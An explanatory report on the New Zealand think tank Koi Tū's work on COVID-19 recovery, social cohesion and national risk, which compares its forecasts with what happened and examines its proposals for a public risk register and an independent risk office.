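# Koi Tū on national risk, catastrophe and societal resilience in New Zealand

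## Koi Tū and its 2020 papers on COVID-19

Koi Tū Centre for Informed Futures is a New Zealand think tank that works on long-term national problems, including social cohesion, youth mental health, new technology and the country's readiness for large shocks. It opened at the University of Auckland in March 2020, the month New Zealand closed its borders and went into its first COVID-19 lockdown. Its first director was Sir Peter Gluckman, a paediatrician by training who had been the Prime Minister's first Chief Science Advisor from 2009 to 2018. Dr Anne Bardsley was his deputy. In *Koi Tū tackles long-term national and global issues*, Gluckman traced the centre's founding to a "relative dearth of long-term thinking" in New Zealand policy. Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei, a Māori tribal group of central Auckland, named the centre. *Koi* is the sharp point of an arrow, and *tū* means to stand.

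The university no longer runs Koi Tū, which became an independent charitable trust on 1 April 2025 but still works from the same premises. According to Koi Tū's *Andrew Poole appointed as CEO*, the trust created the post of chief executive about fifteen months later, Poole holds it on an interim basis, and Gluckman is now Director of Research and Policy. Hema Sridhar is deputy director, and Bardsley is not on the current staff list in Koi Tū's *Our people*.

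A *national risk* is a hazard or threat serious enough that the whole of government needs to prepare for it and respond to it. *Societal resilience* is the ability of people, communities and institutions to withstand a shock, recover and adapt. *Social cohesion* is the trust and cooperation between citizens, and between citizens and institutions, that allow a society to act together. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of serious harm to humanity worldwide, such as nuclear war or an extreme pandemic. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Gluckman and Bardsley use "existential" more loosely. In 2020 they called climate change and environmental degradation "the other existential threats", which suggests very grave dangers rather than human extinction.

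### Eight papers in seven months

*The Future is Now* is a series of eight discussion papers that Gluckman and Bardsley led between 17 April and 16 November 2020. According to Koi Tū's *The Future is Now Conversation Series*, the opening paper surveyed the pandemic's implications for the whole country. Papers followed on social cohesion (4 May), New Zealand's place in the world (20 May), the environment (29 May), mental wellbeing (12 June) and food and farming (17 June). A paper on the economy came nearly five months later, after a general election (6 November), and a long closing paper tried to combine everything in one programme (16 November).

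A common concern in the papers on single sectors is reliance on too few markets, industries or sources of tax revenue. On foreign relations, Koi Tū's experts wanted New Zealand to use its COVID-free reputation while diversifying its markets and products, Scoop reported. On the environment, they wanted government, industry, iwi (Māori tribes) and communities to align their goals, and suggested a Sustainability Commission modelled on the existing Climate Change Commission. The food paper dealt with how farming could remain the mainstay of exports while doing less damage to land and water. The economists argued that relying on a small number of industries exposes the country to global shocks, and that relying on income tax will cause trouble as patterns of work change.

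According to Koi Tū's *The future is now*, conversations with academic and sector leaders, and their feedback, shaped the form and content of the opening paper. Later papers drew on people in industry, universities and government in the same way. The closing paper names fourteen participants. They include Rob Fyfe, a former chief executive of Air New Zealand, and the economist Arthur Grimes, but also Koi Tū's own chair, Bridget Coates, and Andrew Grant, whom it acknowledges as a sponsor. The group is well connected but small. Gluckman and Bardsley write that strategic change is "wanted by many" but cite no survey.

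### The argument for a reset

Koi Tū repeated one proposition throughout the series, from April to November: however well New Zealand coped with the virus, the effects would be large enough to trigger a *reset*, its word for a deliberate rethinking of national direction.

In their April paper, *The Future Is Now*, Gluckman and Bardsley called it "naive to imagine a return to the world of 2019". Borders had shut, supply chains had broken and consumer spending was about to fall. Tourism and international education, two large export earners, had lost their customers. By November they had also compared the pandemic to the Great Depression and the Second World War, which had each ended in new economic and political arrangements.

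The series takes its title from the claim that most of the hard questions were coming anyway and the pandemic brought them forward. In *The Future is Now*, the closing paper, Gluckman and Bardsley (2020) concede that the virus "does not substantively change the range of issues" facing the country, but it did expose them. Fees from foreign students had hidden years of underinvestment in universities, which became visible once the students stopped coming. Orchards and technology firms found that they could not fill their jobs without migrants. Passages of the April paper, reproduced in BayBuzz's *The future is now*, suggested that trade-offs which had seemed politically impossible might look credible in the crisis, and warned against hastily rebuilding business models that were "essentially ticking time bombs" for the climate.

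Choices such as a land tax, a new migration policy or a different constitutional settlement between Māori and the Crown will hurt or offend somebody, and people accept this only if they trust the process and one another. New Zealanders had just shown during the lockdown that they could act together even when it required great sacrifice, so Gluckman and Bardsley reasoned that the country could, for a while, make collective decisions it had put off for decades.

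The paper concluded that the work should begin at once, because trust would fade and emergency decisions on debt, borders and subsidies would set the country's course by default if nobody chose one. It called for a national conversation that looked ahead to 2030, the target year of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and 2040, the bicentenary of the Treaty of Waitangi between Māori and the British Crown. It proposed holding this conversation through citizens' juries and stronger parliamentary committees so that it would outlast the three-year electoral cycle.

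The argument is weakest where it links the shock to a reset. The Depression and the war wrecked the old arrangements, whereas New Zealand's existing arrangements had worked unusually well in 2020, so the country had less reason to rebuild them. Gluckman and Bardsley partly recognised this, allowing that a reset "may be harder to achieve, or may be only local".

### Why schools and mental health count as disaster preparedness

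Much of Koi Tū's thinking on resilience follows from the fact that a lockdown works only if people comply, because no police force can keep five million people at home against their will.

Spoonley, Gluckman and colleagues (2020), in *He Oranga Hou* ("the new wellbeing"), define social cohesion as high trust, a sense of belonging, willingness to take part and help others, and policies that ensure social and economic inclusion. They divide it into belonging, inclusion, participation, recognition of diversity, and legitimacy, meaning confidence in public institutions. For Māori, they add, cohesion also involves *mana motuhake*, control over one's own individual and collective identity. Their evidence that social cohesion was high in New Zealand came from the first weeks of lockdown. In a Colmar Brunton poll, 87% approved of the government's handling of the pandemic, compared with an average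 of 50% in the G7 countries. Google's phone location data showed that non-grocery retail shopping on a Sunday in late March was down 91% from earlier Sundays that year, about twice the fall in the United States.

They also described how cohesion breaks down. In the acute phase, nobody keeps count of who gets what. As the emergency drags on, people start to, and regions and industries compete for help. People increasingly suspect that others are free riding or that the state is favouring some groups. Once they think the bargain has been broken, authorities have to monitor more and communities cooperate less, and lost cohesion is very hard to win back. The authors thought the short electoral cycle, top-down control and the return of political and economic self-interest would speed the decline. They asked agencies to design policy jointly with communities instead of consulting them only as a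 formality, to publish the evidence behind decisions, and to start measuring cohesion properly, since New Zealand lacked many of the indicators.

Inequality matters because a shock does most harm to people with the least to spare, and because people whom institutions have failed before have less reason to trust them now. Gluckman and Bardsley report that in Koi Tū's research with Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei, nearly half of the young people lacked adequate devices and internet connections when schooling went online. So children in some households lost months of learning during a closure that only inconvenienced others. *He Oranga Hou* also discusses the newly poor, the "unexpected" unemployed who had never needed help before and might be too embarrassed to ask for it.

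As a long-term measure, the closing paper recommends early childhood teaching that builds executive function, the capacity to plan and regulate emotion, because the authors regard this as the root of psychological resilience in later life. It also recommends that schools teach critical thinking, partly as a defence against misinformation.

*Protecting and Promoting Mental Wellbeing* (Poulton, Gluckman and colleagues, 2020) distinguished people who were vulnerable before COVID-19 from those the pandemic had made vulnerable, and considered Māori, Pacific peoples, the young and adults separately. Richie Poulton, who directed a long-running study of people born in Dunedin, estimated in The Dunedin Study's *New Report out today* (2020) that mental health problems affect about 20% of the population in any year and that the share could temporarily reach 40%. Clinical services cannot double in a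 few months, which is why the slogan was "go early, go hard, go local" and why Gluckman insisted, in Koi Tū's *Mental wellbeing after Covid-19*, on prevention in communities. The Ministry of Health welcomed the report and said it was already working on many of the recommendations, according to Scoop's *Ministry Of Health Welcomes Recommendations Of Post-COVID Mental Wellbeing Report*. Five months later, Gluckman and Bardsley were still worried that the government would fall back on a centralised model.

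The April paper gives only a few lines to more conventional preparedness, but they matter for what Koi Tū wrote later. Gluckman and Bardsley asked whether New Zealand had the right tools for identifying and managing risk. They raised questions about the national risk register (the government's list and assessment of national risks) and described "general deficiencies in foresighting and horizon scanning", or looking systematically for trouble ahead. In an early commentary on the International Science Council's website, Koi Tū had raised the same doubt, asking whether the structures for thinking about risk were right. By November its criticism was more specific. It said the public service was short of foresight skills and of deep subject expertise in its upper ranks.

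If preparedness includes schooling, poverty and mental health, it is hard to say what it excludes. The closing paper covers tax, migration, universities, local government and genetic technology. It singles out schooling as especially urgent but otherwise sets no priorities, and it gives no cost estimates.

Two geographers have criticised the concept of social cohesion itself. In *Trouble with social cohesion*, Lewis and Morgan (2021) disputed Koi Tū's explanation of the first lockdown as a triumph of cohesiveness and argued, as the Delta variant spread, that geography and politics deserved more attention. Their doubts about causes are reasonable, because New Zealand is a remote island country that the virus reached late, as Gluckman and Bardsley themselves say, and good polls during a successful lockdown cannot show whether trust caused the success or resulted from it. Lewis (2026), in *Is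 the concept of 'social cohesion' just obfuscation?*, went further and said that the term hides inequality behind talk of shared values. That criticism is only partly fair to *He Oranga Hou*, because Spoonley and colleagues included equity of opportunities and outcomes in their definition. But a concept that covers trust, fairness and good policy together cannot easily explain any one of them.

### The forecasts and the record

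Koi Tū's *How to move from Level 4 to Level 2* appeared on 17 April 2020, when New Zealand was at level 4, the strictest of four alert levels. Gluckman and Bardsley suggested that with tight borders the country could reach a modified level 2 "within a few weeks". The conditions were that infections did not rebound for one or two viral cycles (14 to 28 days) after the first easing, and that rapid contact tracing was already working. Newshub's *Coronavirus* (2020) reported that the Prime Minister, Jacinda Ardern, had ruled out skipping level 3. Level 3 began on 28 April and level 2 on 14 May, just under four weeks after the paper appeared and 16 days after the first easing.

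The timing was good, but the content was a little optimistic. Gluckman's "level 2+" kept only strict border control and limits on very large gatherings, while the actual level 2 began by capping most gatherings at ten people. Rules similar to his took effect with level 1 on 9 June.

The border caused a sharper dispute. In July Gluckman, Fyfe and the former prime minister Helen Clark argued that new community cases were "logically inevitable" and that New Zealand should therefore reopen sooner. Plank, James and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *How New Zealand could keep eliminating coronavirus at its border for months*. In their model, each infected arrival had about a one in a thousand chance of leaving quarantine while still infectious. With about twelve infected people arriving each week, that meant roughly one escape every eighteen months if everyone followed the rules. Less than four weeks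 later Auckland had an outbreak and was back in lockdown. Gluckman's side was right that the virus would get in, but it did not follow that New Zealand should reopen sooner. Auckland eliminated the outbreak, New Zealanders lived with few domestic restrictions for most of the next year, and most adults were vaccinated before the virus spread widely.

In November 2020 Gluckman and Bardsley predicted "at least 12–18 months of uncertainty and viral risk", a period ending between November 2021 and May 2022. Delta put the whole country back into level 4 on 17 August 2021. Auckland stayed under some form of lockdown until early December, and the border did not open fully until 31 July 2022, twenty months after the paper. The forecast holds only because it included the words "at least". It was also a safe forecast, because a government paper from the first lockdown, the Department of the Prime Minister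 and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Preparing to Review New Zealand's Alert Level 4 Status* (2023), had already allowed for "another year or 18 months of cycling between levels".

Koi Tū was more accurate about trust. In May 2020, when approval was near its peak, Gluckman warned in the University of Auckland's *Social cohesion threatened in post-Covid-19 world* (2020) that trust in government would begin to waver. By November he and Bardsley were citing weaker solidarity in the second Auckland lockdown. An opinion piece in the NZ Herald dated the visible divisions to late 2021, and early in 2022 opponents of vaccine mandates occupied the grounds of Parliament for three weeks. Trust has also fallen over the longer term. Lewis cites a 2026 report by the Helen Clark Foundation, a think tank, in which indicators of trust are at a record low, although more than eight in ten people still feel they belong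 in the country. In the terms of *He Oranga Hou*, legitimacy has suffered much more obviously than belonging.

That decline came about somewhat differently from how Koi Tū had expected. *He Oranga Hou* stressed recession and, drawing on Treasury's scenarios, projected that unemployment would peak "well above 10%". It peaked at 5.3% in the September quarter of 2020. The most visible anger of 2021 and 2022 was about mandates. Spoonley and colleagues had written that emergency powers should be proportionate and limited in time, which fits what happened better than their economic projection does.

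A Royal Commission, New Zealand's most formal kind of public inquiry, has since reviewed the response in two phases. The first ended in November 2024 with 39 recommendations, according to the Science Media Centre's *Learning from NZ's response to Covid-19*. The second, under new commissioners, reported on 10 March 2026 and focused on decisions made between February 2021 and October 2022. Hunt (2026), in *Covid-19 Inquiry finds government's response slow, but balanced*, wrote that the inquiry found the decisions considered and appropriate but the response slow in parts.

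Several of the 24 new recommendations from the Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned, listed in Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*, resemble what Koi Tū wrote in 2020. The commissioners want a future government to present elimination as temporary from the start. In November 2020, Gluckman and Bardsley had pressed for a plan on "how and when to re-engage with the world". The commissioners also want officials to follow research on social cohesion and to improve both public health and economic modelling. At the end of their *Phase Two Main Report* (2026), they argue that investment in good decision-making during "peacetime" will "pay dividends in emergencies". This is a narrower version of Koi Tū's preparedness argument, because it supports better institutions but gives no particular support to a new national direction.

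The pandemic did not trigger the forecast reset. In November 2020, Gluckman and Bardsley were already complaining that "relatively little forward planning seems to be going on". They welcomed a broad political consensus on replacing the Resource Management Act, the main planning and environmental law. Parliament passed replacements in August 2023, but after that year's election a new majority repealed them before Christmas. The reset was supposed to end this kind of partisan reversal. Although the forecast failed, whether the country would have been wise to attempt a reset remains an open question.

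In September 2021, while Auckland was in lockdown, Koi Tū published a commentary on the transitions and trade-offs ahead. That December, *Sustaining Aotearoa New Zealand as a cohesive society* (Gluckman, Bardsley and colleagues, 2021) discussed cohesion again, at length. By then Gluckman had become president of the International Science Council, a global body of scientific organisations. The Council's 2022 report on the pandemic covered the same themes for an international readership, treating COVID-19 as a long disruption to societies as well as a health emergency.

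## Why governments fail to prepare for foreseeable disasters

Koi Tū's 2020 papers gave only a few lines to how the state handles risk, but Gluckman and Bardsley (2021) devoted 30 pages to it in *Uncertain but inevitable*. They examined *high-impact risks*, which are rare but foreseeable events, such as COVID-19, that are very damaging and whose timing is unknown. They asked why governments so often fail to prepare for these events despite expert warnings, and returned to the question in March 2023, after floods and a cyclone had devastated parts of the North Island.

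### Uncertain and inevitable at once

Suppose a flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of avoiding it is 0.99 for one year, 0.99³ for a three-year parliamentary term and 0.99⁵⁰ for 50 years. The flood therefore has about a 3% chance of happening during the term and about a 40% chance of happening within 50 years. A minister who serves one term and ignores the risk will almost certainly leave office before the flood happens, but a child born during that term may well experience it.

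"Inevitable" is a more accurate word when a country faces many such dangers than when it faces a single one with a 40% chance of occurring. If it faces ten independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 26% in a single term and above 99% over 50 years, though nobody can say in advance which it will be.

Real estimates are much rougher. In 2025 the British government put the chance of severe space weather within five years at 5–25%, according to the NAO, the UK's public spending watchdog. If the yearly chance stays constant, that implies a 40–94% chance over 50 years.

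### The argument

The argument starts from the state's duty to protect citizens against foreseeable risks, which Gluckman described as an underlying contract in *Investment in mitigating risk is always a difficult Government decision*. The duty has limits, in that the public expects governments to avoid some kinds of risk or to keep their effects "within acceptable boundaries", according to PreventionWeb's summary of the report, *Uncertain but inevitable*.

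Preparing for disasters costs money now, and if the money is well spent, no disaster follows. "No one gets credit for preventing disasters happening," Gluckman said in Koi Tū's *Rethink needed about how Governments manage risk*. A politician who strengthens a bridge has to raise taxes or give up something else, and voters cannot tell afterwards whether the bridge would have fallen without the work.

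Psychology makes delay easier. In *Governments must not just identify risks but prepare to deal with them* (2021), from New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, Gluckman described the temptation to say "oh it won't happen in our lifetime". Bardsley blamed a national attitude of "she'll be right", a local phrase meaning that things will work out. In a passage quoted in Climate Adaptation Platform's *How Can Governments Prepare for and Manage High Impact Risks*, Gluckman and Bardsley attribute inaction to communication, judgment, politics and cognitive bias rather than an inability to identify hazards.

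Governments also fail to prepare when a disaster spans several departments. A long power failure soon affects hospitals, banks and water suppliers, so no single minister is responsible for it. Gluckman cited the commission on the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, which found that some central agencies had focused narrowly on one class of risk.

The last premise is that nobody can hold a minister to account for neglecting a risk that appears on no published list, which is why the secrecy of the national risk register mattered so much to Koi Tū. Gluckman thought this suited politicians. He told RNZ that accountability for managing risk is very clear in private companies but less clear in government because of the electoral process.

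Together these premises explain why a government might prepare too little. Whether it does depends on what the preparation would cost and how much harm it would prevent, which the premises don't cover.

### Space weather and other cases

Solar eruptions disturb the space around the Earth, usually without anyone noticing, but a severe disturbance can ground aircraft, cut power and disrupt satellites. While Gluckman was Chief Science Advisor, New Zealand officials had to consider that a major one might happen. It did not, but by Gluckman's account the scare did more than the earthquakes and shipwreck of the same period to start the rethink of how the government assessed risk. He met hesitation among officials and politicians, though not from the three prime ministers he served, and in 2021 he described much of the resulting work as "incomplete and hidden".

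The case fits the argument well, because the threat crosses many ministries, few voters think about it and governments get no credit for being ready. But officials still started a reform after a near miss, with no damage or public anger to push them. So the biases and incentives Koi Tū describes slow governments down but don't prevent them from responding to warnings.

Koi Tū also listed several events that had done damage. In September 2017 the pipeline carrying fuel from the Marsden Point refinery to Auckland ruptured, and airlines cancelled flights for lack of jet fuel. Whakaari/White Island, an active volcano that tourists visited, erupted in December 2019 and killed 22 people. In September 2020 strong gusts blew a truck into the Auckland Harbour Bridge, damaging a strut and closing lanes for weeks. Whakaari is the clearest case of people having an assessment and not acting on it, because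 tours continued after scientists raised the volcano's alert level some weeks before the eruption. The pipeline and the bridge show the more ordinary problem of relying on one link when a backup would cost money every year and mostly sit idle.

A list of failures compiled afterwards cannot show how often governments fail to prepare. Gluckman acknowledged that New Zealand had been well prepared for some events. In 2023 PHCC, a New Zealand public health communication centre, criticised short-term policymaking much as Koi Tū did, but cited building codes that reduce earthquake damage as one sign of long-term thinking. Governments adopted those codes under the influence of the same voters and human biases, so a full explanation would also have to cover why some rare dangers get attention.

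### Risk listening and Cyclone Gabrielle

*Risk listening* is Koi Tū's term for how well policymakers and the public take in and act on risk assessments. Koi Tū's *Risk assessment* describes the problem as a gap between the technical assessment and the response, and includes the question of what the listeners need. Risk communication is the assessor's job of choosing clear words, publishing in time and reaching the people in danger. An assessor can do all of this well and change nothing if the minister who reads the assessment thinks it alarmist, has no budget to act on it or would rather not have seen it. Gluckman had encountered some people who feared that openness would frighten the public, and others who denied the analyses or found reasons to avoid being accountable for them. Gluckman's (2021) *Opening remarks to International Research for Disaster Risk international conference* named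 policymakers' perceptions of risk and the lack of formal institutions for assessing it as often the biggest barriers to reducing disasters.

Record rain flooded Auckland in late January 2023 and killed four people, and Cyclone Gabrielle hit the North Island about two weeks later. In *Risk listening*, Gluckman and Bardsley took the poor preparation and response as evidence of a "deep disconnect" between risk science and decisions. They also wanted assessments to cover *compounding risk*, in which hazards or stresses coincide or trigger one another and cause more harm than each would alone. Koi Tū's *National risk assessment authority needed to better prepare for risk* describes climate change, widening inequity and the loss of social cohesion as stresses that amplify a hazard. Bardsley added that disadvantaged people always suffer more, as Koi Tū had argued in 2020.

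In April 2024, after more than 200 interviews, a government inquiry reported on the storms. It attributed some of the failure to delivery. The NZ Herald reported that the warning system left many people in Hawke's Bay feeling abandoned. Ministers listening better does little for a household that gets no useful warning. Koi Tū worried about cohesion, but the inquiry's evidence pointed the other way. According to RNZ (2024), it found that communities had "courageously supported each other".

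The political reporter Adam Pearse wrote that the inquiry also cited an official assessment of Gabrielle as a "moderate scale event". The storms still cost between $9 billion and $14.5 billion. If a moderate event can cause that much damage, much of the problem was where people had built. The inquiry noted that homes on flood plains will flood however good the emergency service is.

The best support for risk listening comes from research outside Koi Tū. In *Perpetuating Disasters*, Tombs, Lawrence and Bell (2026) examined New Zealand's reviews of past storms, floods and earthquakes and found that many reviewers complained that nobody had carried out the recommendations of earlier reviews. The 2024 inquiry said it was "frustrated" by this. Officials had commissioned, received and published the advice, so poor communication is an unlikely explanation.

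But Tombs and colleagues put less weight on psychology than Koi Tū does. Alongside what they call institutional amnesia, they blame more urgent demands, such as housing and economic growth, and a reluctance to interfere with existing land uses. They also repeat a 1986 warning about the "levee effect". A stopbank, or flood wall, protects land only up to a certain size of flood, but people build more houses behind it, so a bigger flood does more damage than it would have done before the stopbank was built. The government has then spent money on preparing and still increased its potential losses. Koi Tū writes mostly about governments doing too little and says less about preparations that add to the risk.

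### Do voters reward preparation?

Most research testing the claim that nobody gets credit for an averted disaster is American. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

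A 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, cut disaster damage over the next four-year election cycle by an estimated $49 million, or more than $7 for each dollar spent. Flood defences and training continue to reduce damage in later cycles, though less as they wear out. Including those later savings, discounted to present value, raises the estimate to about $15 for each dollar spent.

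Koi Tū would expect this pattern, but the reasons for it fit its argument less well. Healy and Malhotra doubted that shortsightedness explained the pattern, because spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term. They rewarded money paid directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as grants for clearing debris. This suggests that voters prefer private payments to public goods, or at least notice them more, which a general bias against thinking about the future does not explain.

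*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the opposite. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. The researchers then described a governor seeking re-election who either had or had not raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending on prevention helped the governor about three times as much as spending on relief. The paper also found that voters had approved nine of eleven state referendums devoted to disaster preparedness, a slightly higher share than for referendums in general.

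Both results can be right. The researchers told survey respondents what the governor had spent, but in a real county few people hear about a new drainage scheme, while most people hear about relief after a hurricane. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation, and cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If this explanation is right, politicians do get little credit for prevention, as Gluckman says, but largely because voters do not see it. Judging an imaginary governor is an easy test, though, and eleven referendums is a small sample. New Zealanders also vote for national parties in a proportional system, so the American figures may not apply to them.

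Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that people who had lived through a disaster were no more supportive of preparedness than others. This counts against Bardsley's hope that the pandemic would be a "wake-up call". Support was higher among more patient people and among those who learned, in randomised experiments, that a protective measure was cheap or effective. A risk assessment that lists dangers may therefore persuade fewer people than one that lists what can be done about them and at what cost.

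### When leaving a risk unfunded is reasonable

Governments cannot pay for protection against every foreseeable disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the average loss is $10 million a year. A measure that halves the chance saves an average of $5 million a year. It would be worth funding at $3 million a year but not at $20 million, because that money could pay for hospital treatment instead. Spending more than the average loss makes sense when recovery from a disaster would be impossible, but budgets are still limited. This problem remains despite the American figure of $15 saved per dollar spent, which is an average over past projects. Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably save less.

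A government's failure to prepare for a disaster does not by itself prove that it made a bad decision. Ministers may have weighed the risk properly and been unlucky. Koi Tū accepts part of this. Gluckman wrote that investment in uncertain risks "will always be contested", and he has said that governments have the right to reject expert advice as long as they explain why, which in his view politicians had recently stopped doing. This standard is sensible because it distinguishes a minister who considered a risk and chose to spend the money elsewhere from one who never considered it. But it is hard to reconcile with Koi Tū's other claim, that both risk assessment and the response to it should stay out of politics. Experts can estimate how likely a flood is without taking sides, but whether to protect a flood plain or build houses on it is a political choice.

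The harder problem is getting ministers to give their reasons. Opponents will quote a published refusal after the disaster, so a minister who dislikes being accountable has a strong reason to say nothing. Koi Tū's account of political incentives implies that ministers will not explain themselves voluntarily. It proposes a public register and an independent risk office to make silence more difficult.

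## The case for a public risk register and an independent risk office

To compile a national risk register, officials choose an example scenario for each danger, such as a large earthquake on a particular fault. They estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and record how confident they are in those estimates. Because they use the same method for every risk, a minister can compare a flood with a cyberattack before deciding where to spend money. In New Zealand, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) runs the register and uses it to name the agencies responsible for each risk, find gaps in planning and track progress.

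### A register the public could not read

The register grew out of work that began in about 2014. Security agencies, local bodies and scientific agencies had previously assessed risks in parallel, according to Matt Boyd, an independent researcher on catastrophic risk, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health, in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (2021). A team in DPMC brought the assessments together in a register of 42 risks, which the government kept classified. Two boards of agency leaders, one for hazards and one for national security, oversaw how the government managed the risks.

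Koi Tū objected to secrecy partly because it protects ministers from blame. Gluckman also argued that councils, charities and communities need to know what the analyses contain, because they have to prepare too. He thought openness might have revealed some central agencies' narrow focus much earlier than the inquiry into the Christchurch mosque shootings did.

In 2018, officials drafted a National Risk Report for publication. It covered 22 hazards and threats and was intended for infrastructure companies as well as public agencies. Gluckman and his successor as Chief Science Advisor, Juliet Gerrard, signed a foreword that promised more transparency and compared the report with those of Norway and Britain. Ministers saw the draft, but it never went to Cabinet for approval.

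On 12 April 2021, the day RNZ covered *Uncertain but inevitable*, DPMC received a request for the draft register and other documents under the Official Information Act, New Zealand's freedom of information law. It released the draft report twenty months later, after the Ombudsman investigated a complaint about what it was withholding. In the covering letters, included in DPMC's *Official Information Act 1982 request for information relating to National Risk* (2022), officials warned that the draft was out of date and that nobody should assume it was accurate. In 2021, Koi Tū asked for something close to what its director had endorsed three years earlier.

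COVID-19 showed that listing a risk in secret achieves little by itself. A pandemic was one of the 42 risks on New Zealand's list in 2020, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Auditor-General's overview*, yet the first year of the response was still "a steep learning curve". Publishing the list does not guarantee preparedness either. Britain had a public register, and its 2017 edition projected 100 deaths from a new infectious disease, according to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). Anyone could have challenged that figure before 2020, but the country was still unprepared.

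### Koi Tū's two proposals

In 2021 Koi Tū proposed an independent national risk office within the Office of the Auditor-General, which audits public bodies and answers to Parliament. The risk office would maintain a public risk register and oversee agencies' general approach to managing risk. Boyd and Wilson report that Gluckman and Bardsley also wanted outside experts to review the register, and wanted the office to focus on the effects of a disaster because its cause may be uncertain.

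On 27 March 2023, six weeks after Cyclone Gabrielle, Koi Tū proposed a "national risk assessment authority". Gluckman described it as an independent unit reporting to Parliament "rather than the political Executive", and said it "might be a good start". In its announcement, Koi Tū named no host for the unit and put more emphasis on the assessments themselves. It said they should draw on varied expertise, include scenarios for compounding risks and be updated continually with new lessons. It also argued for early warning systems that cover several hazards at once and for better data on who is vulnerable.

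Both versions address secrecy by publishing the register, though the 2023 version is more explicit that it must serve the public as well as policymakers. Both also address political interference by making the people who write the assessment answer to Parliament, so that a minister cannot withhold a finding they dislike. That would have helped in 2018. But the Auditor-General's office already exists, with staff and wide legal powers, whereas Parliament would have to design and fund a new unit.

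The 2021 and 2023 proposals differ most in how they deal with forgotten lessons. The 2021 office would oversee how agencies manage risk, so it could ask whether they had acted on earlier advice. The 2023 unit would add new lessons to the assessment while they were fresh, which would preserve the knowledge but not oblige anyone to use it.

According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Our preparedness and response must keep improving*, part of its 2022 report on the pandemic response, reviewers completed about 50 major reviews of the response between March 2020 and June 2021 and made 1,222 recommendations. DPMC's public account of progress, in August 2021, was a single page that sorted them into ten categories. The government also held back two rapid reviews, from April and October 2020, until late March 2021. With that many recommendations, following up old ones is worth more than producing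 new ones, which favours the 2021 design.

### What the government has published since

In 2023 PHCC still described the register as classified, apart from a few details online. By May 2024 DPMC had a public page listing all 42 risks, with a short description of each and the agencies coordinating work on it. The agency for space weather, which Gluckman credits with starting the rethink, was then "to be confirmed", but the business ministry now has that role.

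A shorter register appeared in November 2025 as an annex to DPMC and Ministry for the Environment's *Building New Zealand’s Long-term Resilience to Hazards* (2025). This is a long-term insights briefing, which department heads must by law publish every three years, independently of ministers. The annex lists 14 hazards, such as earthquakes, and 11 threats, such as terrorism, in which somebody intends harm. DPMC's current page has the same 25 entries but gives the total as 28, apparently because it counts water, telecommunications, transport and energy separately.

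The register is one part of the National Risk and Resilience Framework, the government's system for managing national risks. For each risk, a "strategic coordination agency" leads the long-term work and reports to DPMC on progress. Lead agencies write and rehearse the response plans. Several groups of chief executives, including a National Resilience Board, a National Security Board and a National Emergency Management Board, supervise the system, and DPMC keeps ministers informed. The priorities announced in November 2025 for the following year were planning for catastrophic risks, cost-effective ways of reducing risk, and clearer accountability.

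Koi Tū wanted a register that was public, independent of ministers, continually updated and took account of compounding risk. The present one is public only in outline. The public can see that bank failure and livestock disease are national risks and who handles them, but not which one officials think is more likely, how bad either would be or how ready the country is. The briefing gives more detail on six major hazards. It puts the chance of a rupture on the Alpine Fault, which runs along the South Island, at 75% within 50 years, and says a 1-in-500-year tsunami could kill 33,000 people.

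The register is not independent in Koi Tū's sense. Career officials run it, but they work for the executive, and the prime minister's department is in charge. The briefing is closer to independent because it is written without ministerial direction, but it covers only hazards and is explicitly not government policy.

The briefing covers compounding risk well. It explains how a flood that destroys a bridge can also cut the water, power and fibre lines the bridge carries, and how a cyberattack might coincide with a storm. The public register includes little about how risks compound, and its 2025 drought entry omits the 2024 entry's point that wildfire, flooding and heat waves make drought worse.

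DPMC revises the register, but its public page doesn't explain the changes. Between May 2024 and November 2025, it removed separate entries for corruption, biodiversity loss, soil loss and the depletion of fisheries, and added one for attacks on space assets. The list shrank partly because DPMC merged entries, such as floods with severe weather, but the slow environmental losses seem to have been dropped altogether. Without an explanation, nobody outside government can judge whether officials removed an entry because they learned something or because they wanted a shorter list.

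Officials had started drafting a public report before Koi Tū existed, and in its letter of December 2022 DPMC linked its commitment to transparency to the findings of the Royal Commission on the Christchurch attack. It would therefore be wrong to credit Koi Tū with the greater openness.

### Other designs for the same job

Boyd and Wilson approached the question more systematically than Koi Tū. They argued any body in charge of extreme risks should be anticipatory, central enough to compare all risks, coordinating, apolitical, transparent, adaptive and accountable. They then judged eight possible structures against those criteria. The team in DPMC has the prime minister's attention but works in secret and could serve political ends. A group under the Chief Science Advisor would depend on who held the post. Gluckman's own series of reports on understanding risk stopped when his term ended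 and the government changed.

They saw merit in Koi Tū's choice of the Auditor-General, who is apolitical and powerful, but feared that risk would be one job among many in an office accustomed to auditing. The job requires imagining events that have not yet happened, while auditors mostly check past ones. They preferred a new Parliamentary Commissioner for Extreme Risks, modelled on the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment and working with a select committee. They also thought Koi Tū's focus on "inevitable" risks was too narrow because it left out some of the gravest, including nuclear winter and synthetic biology.

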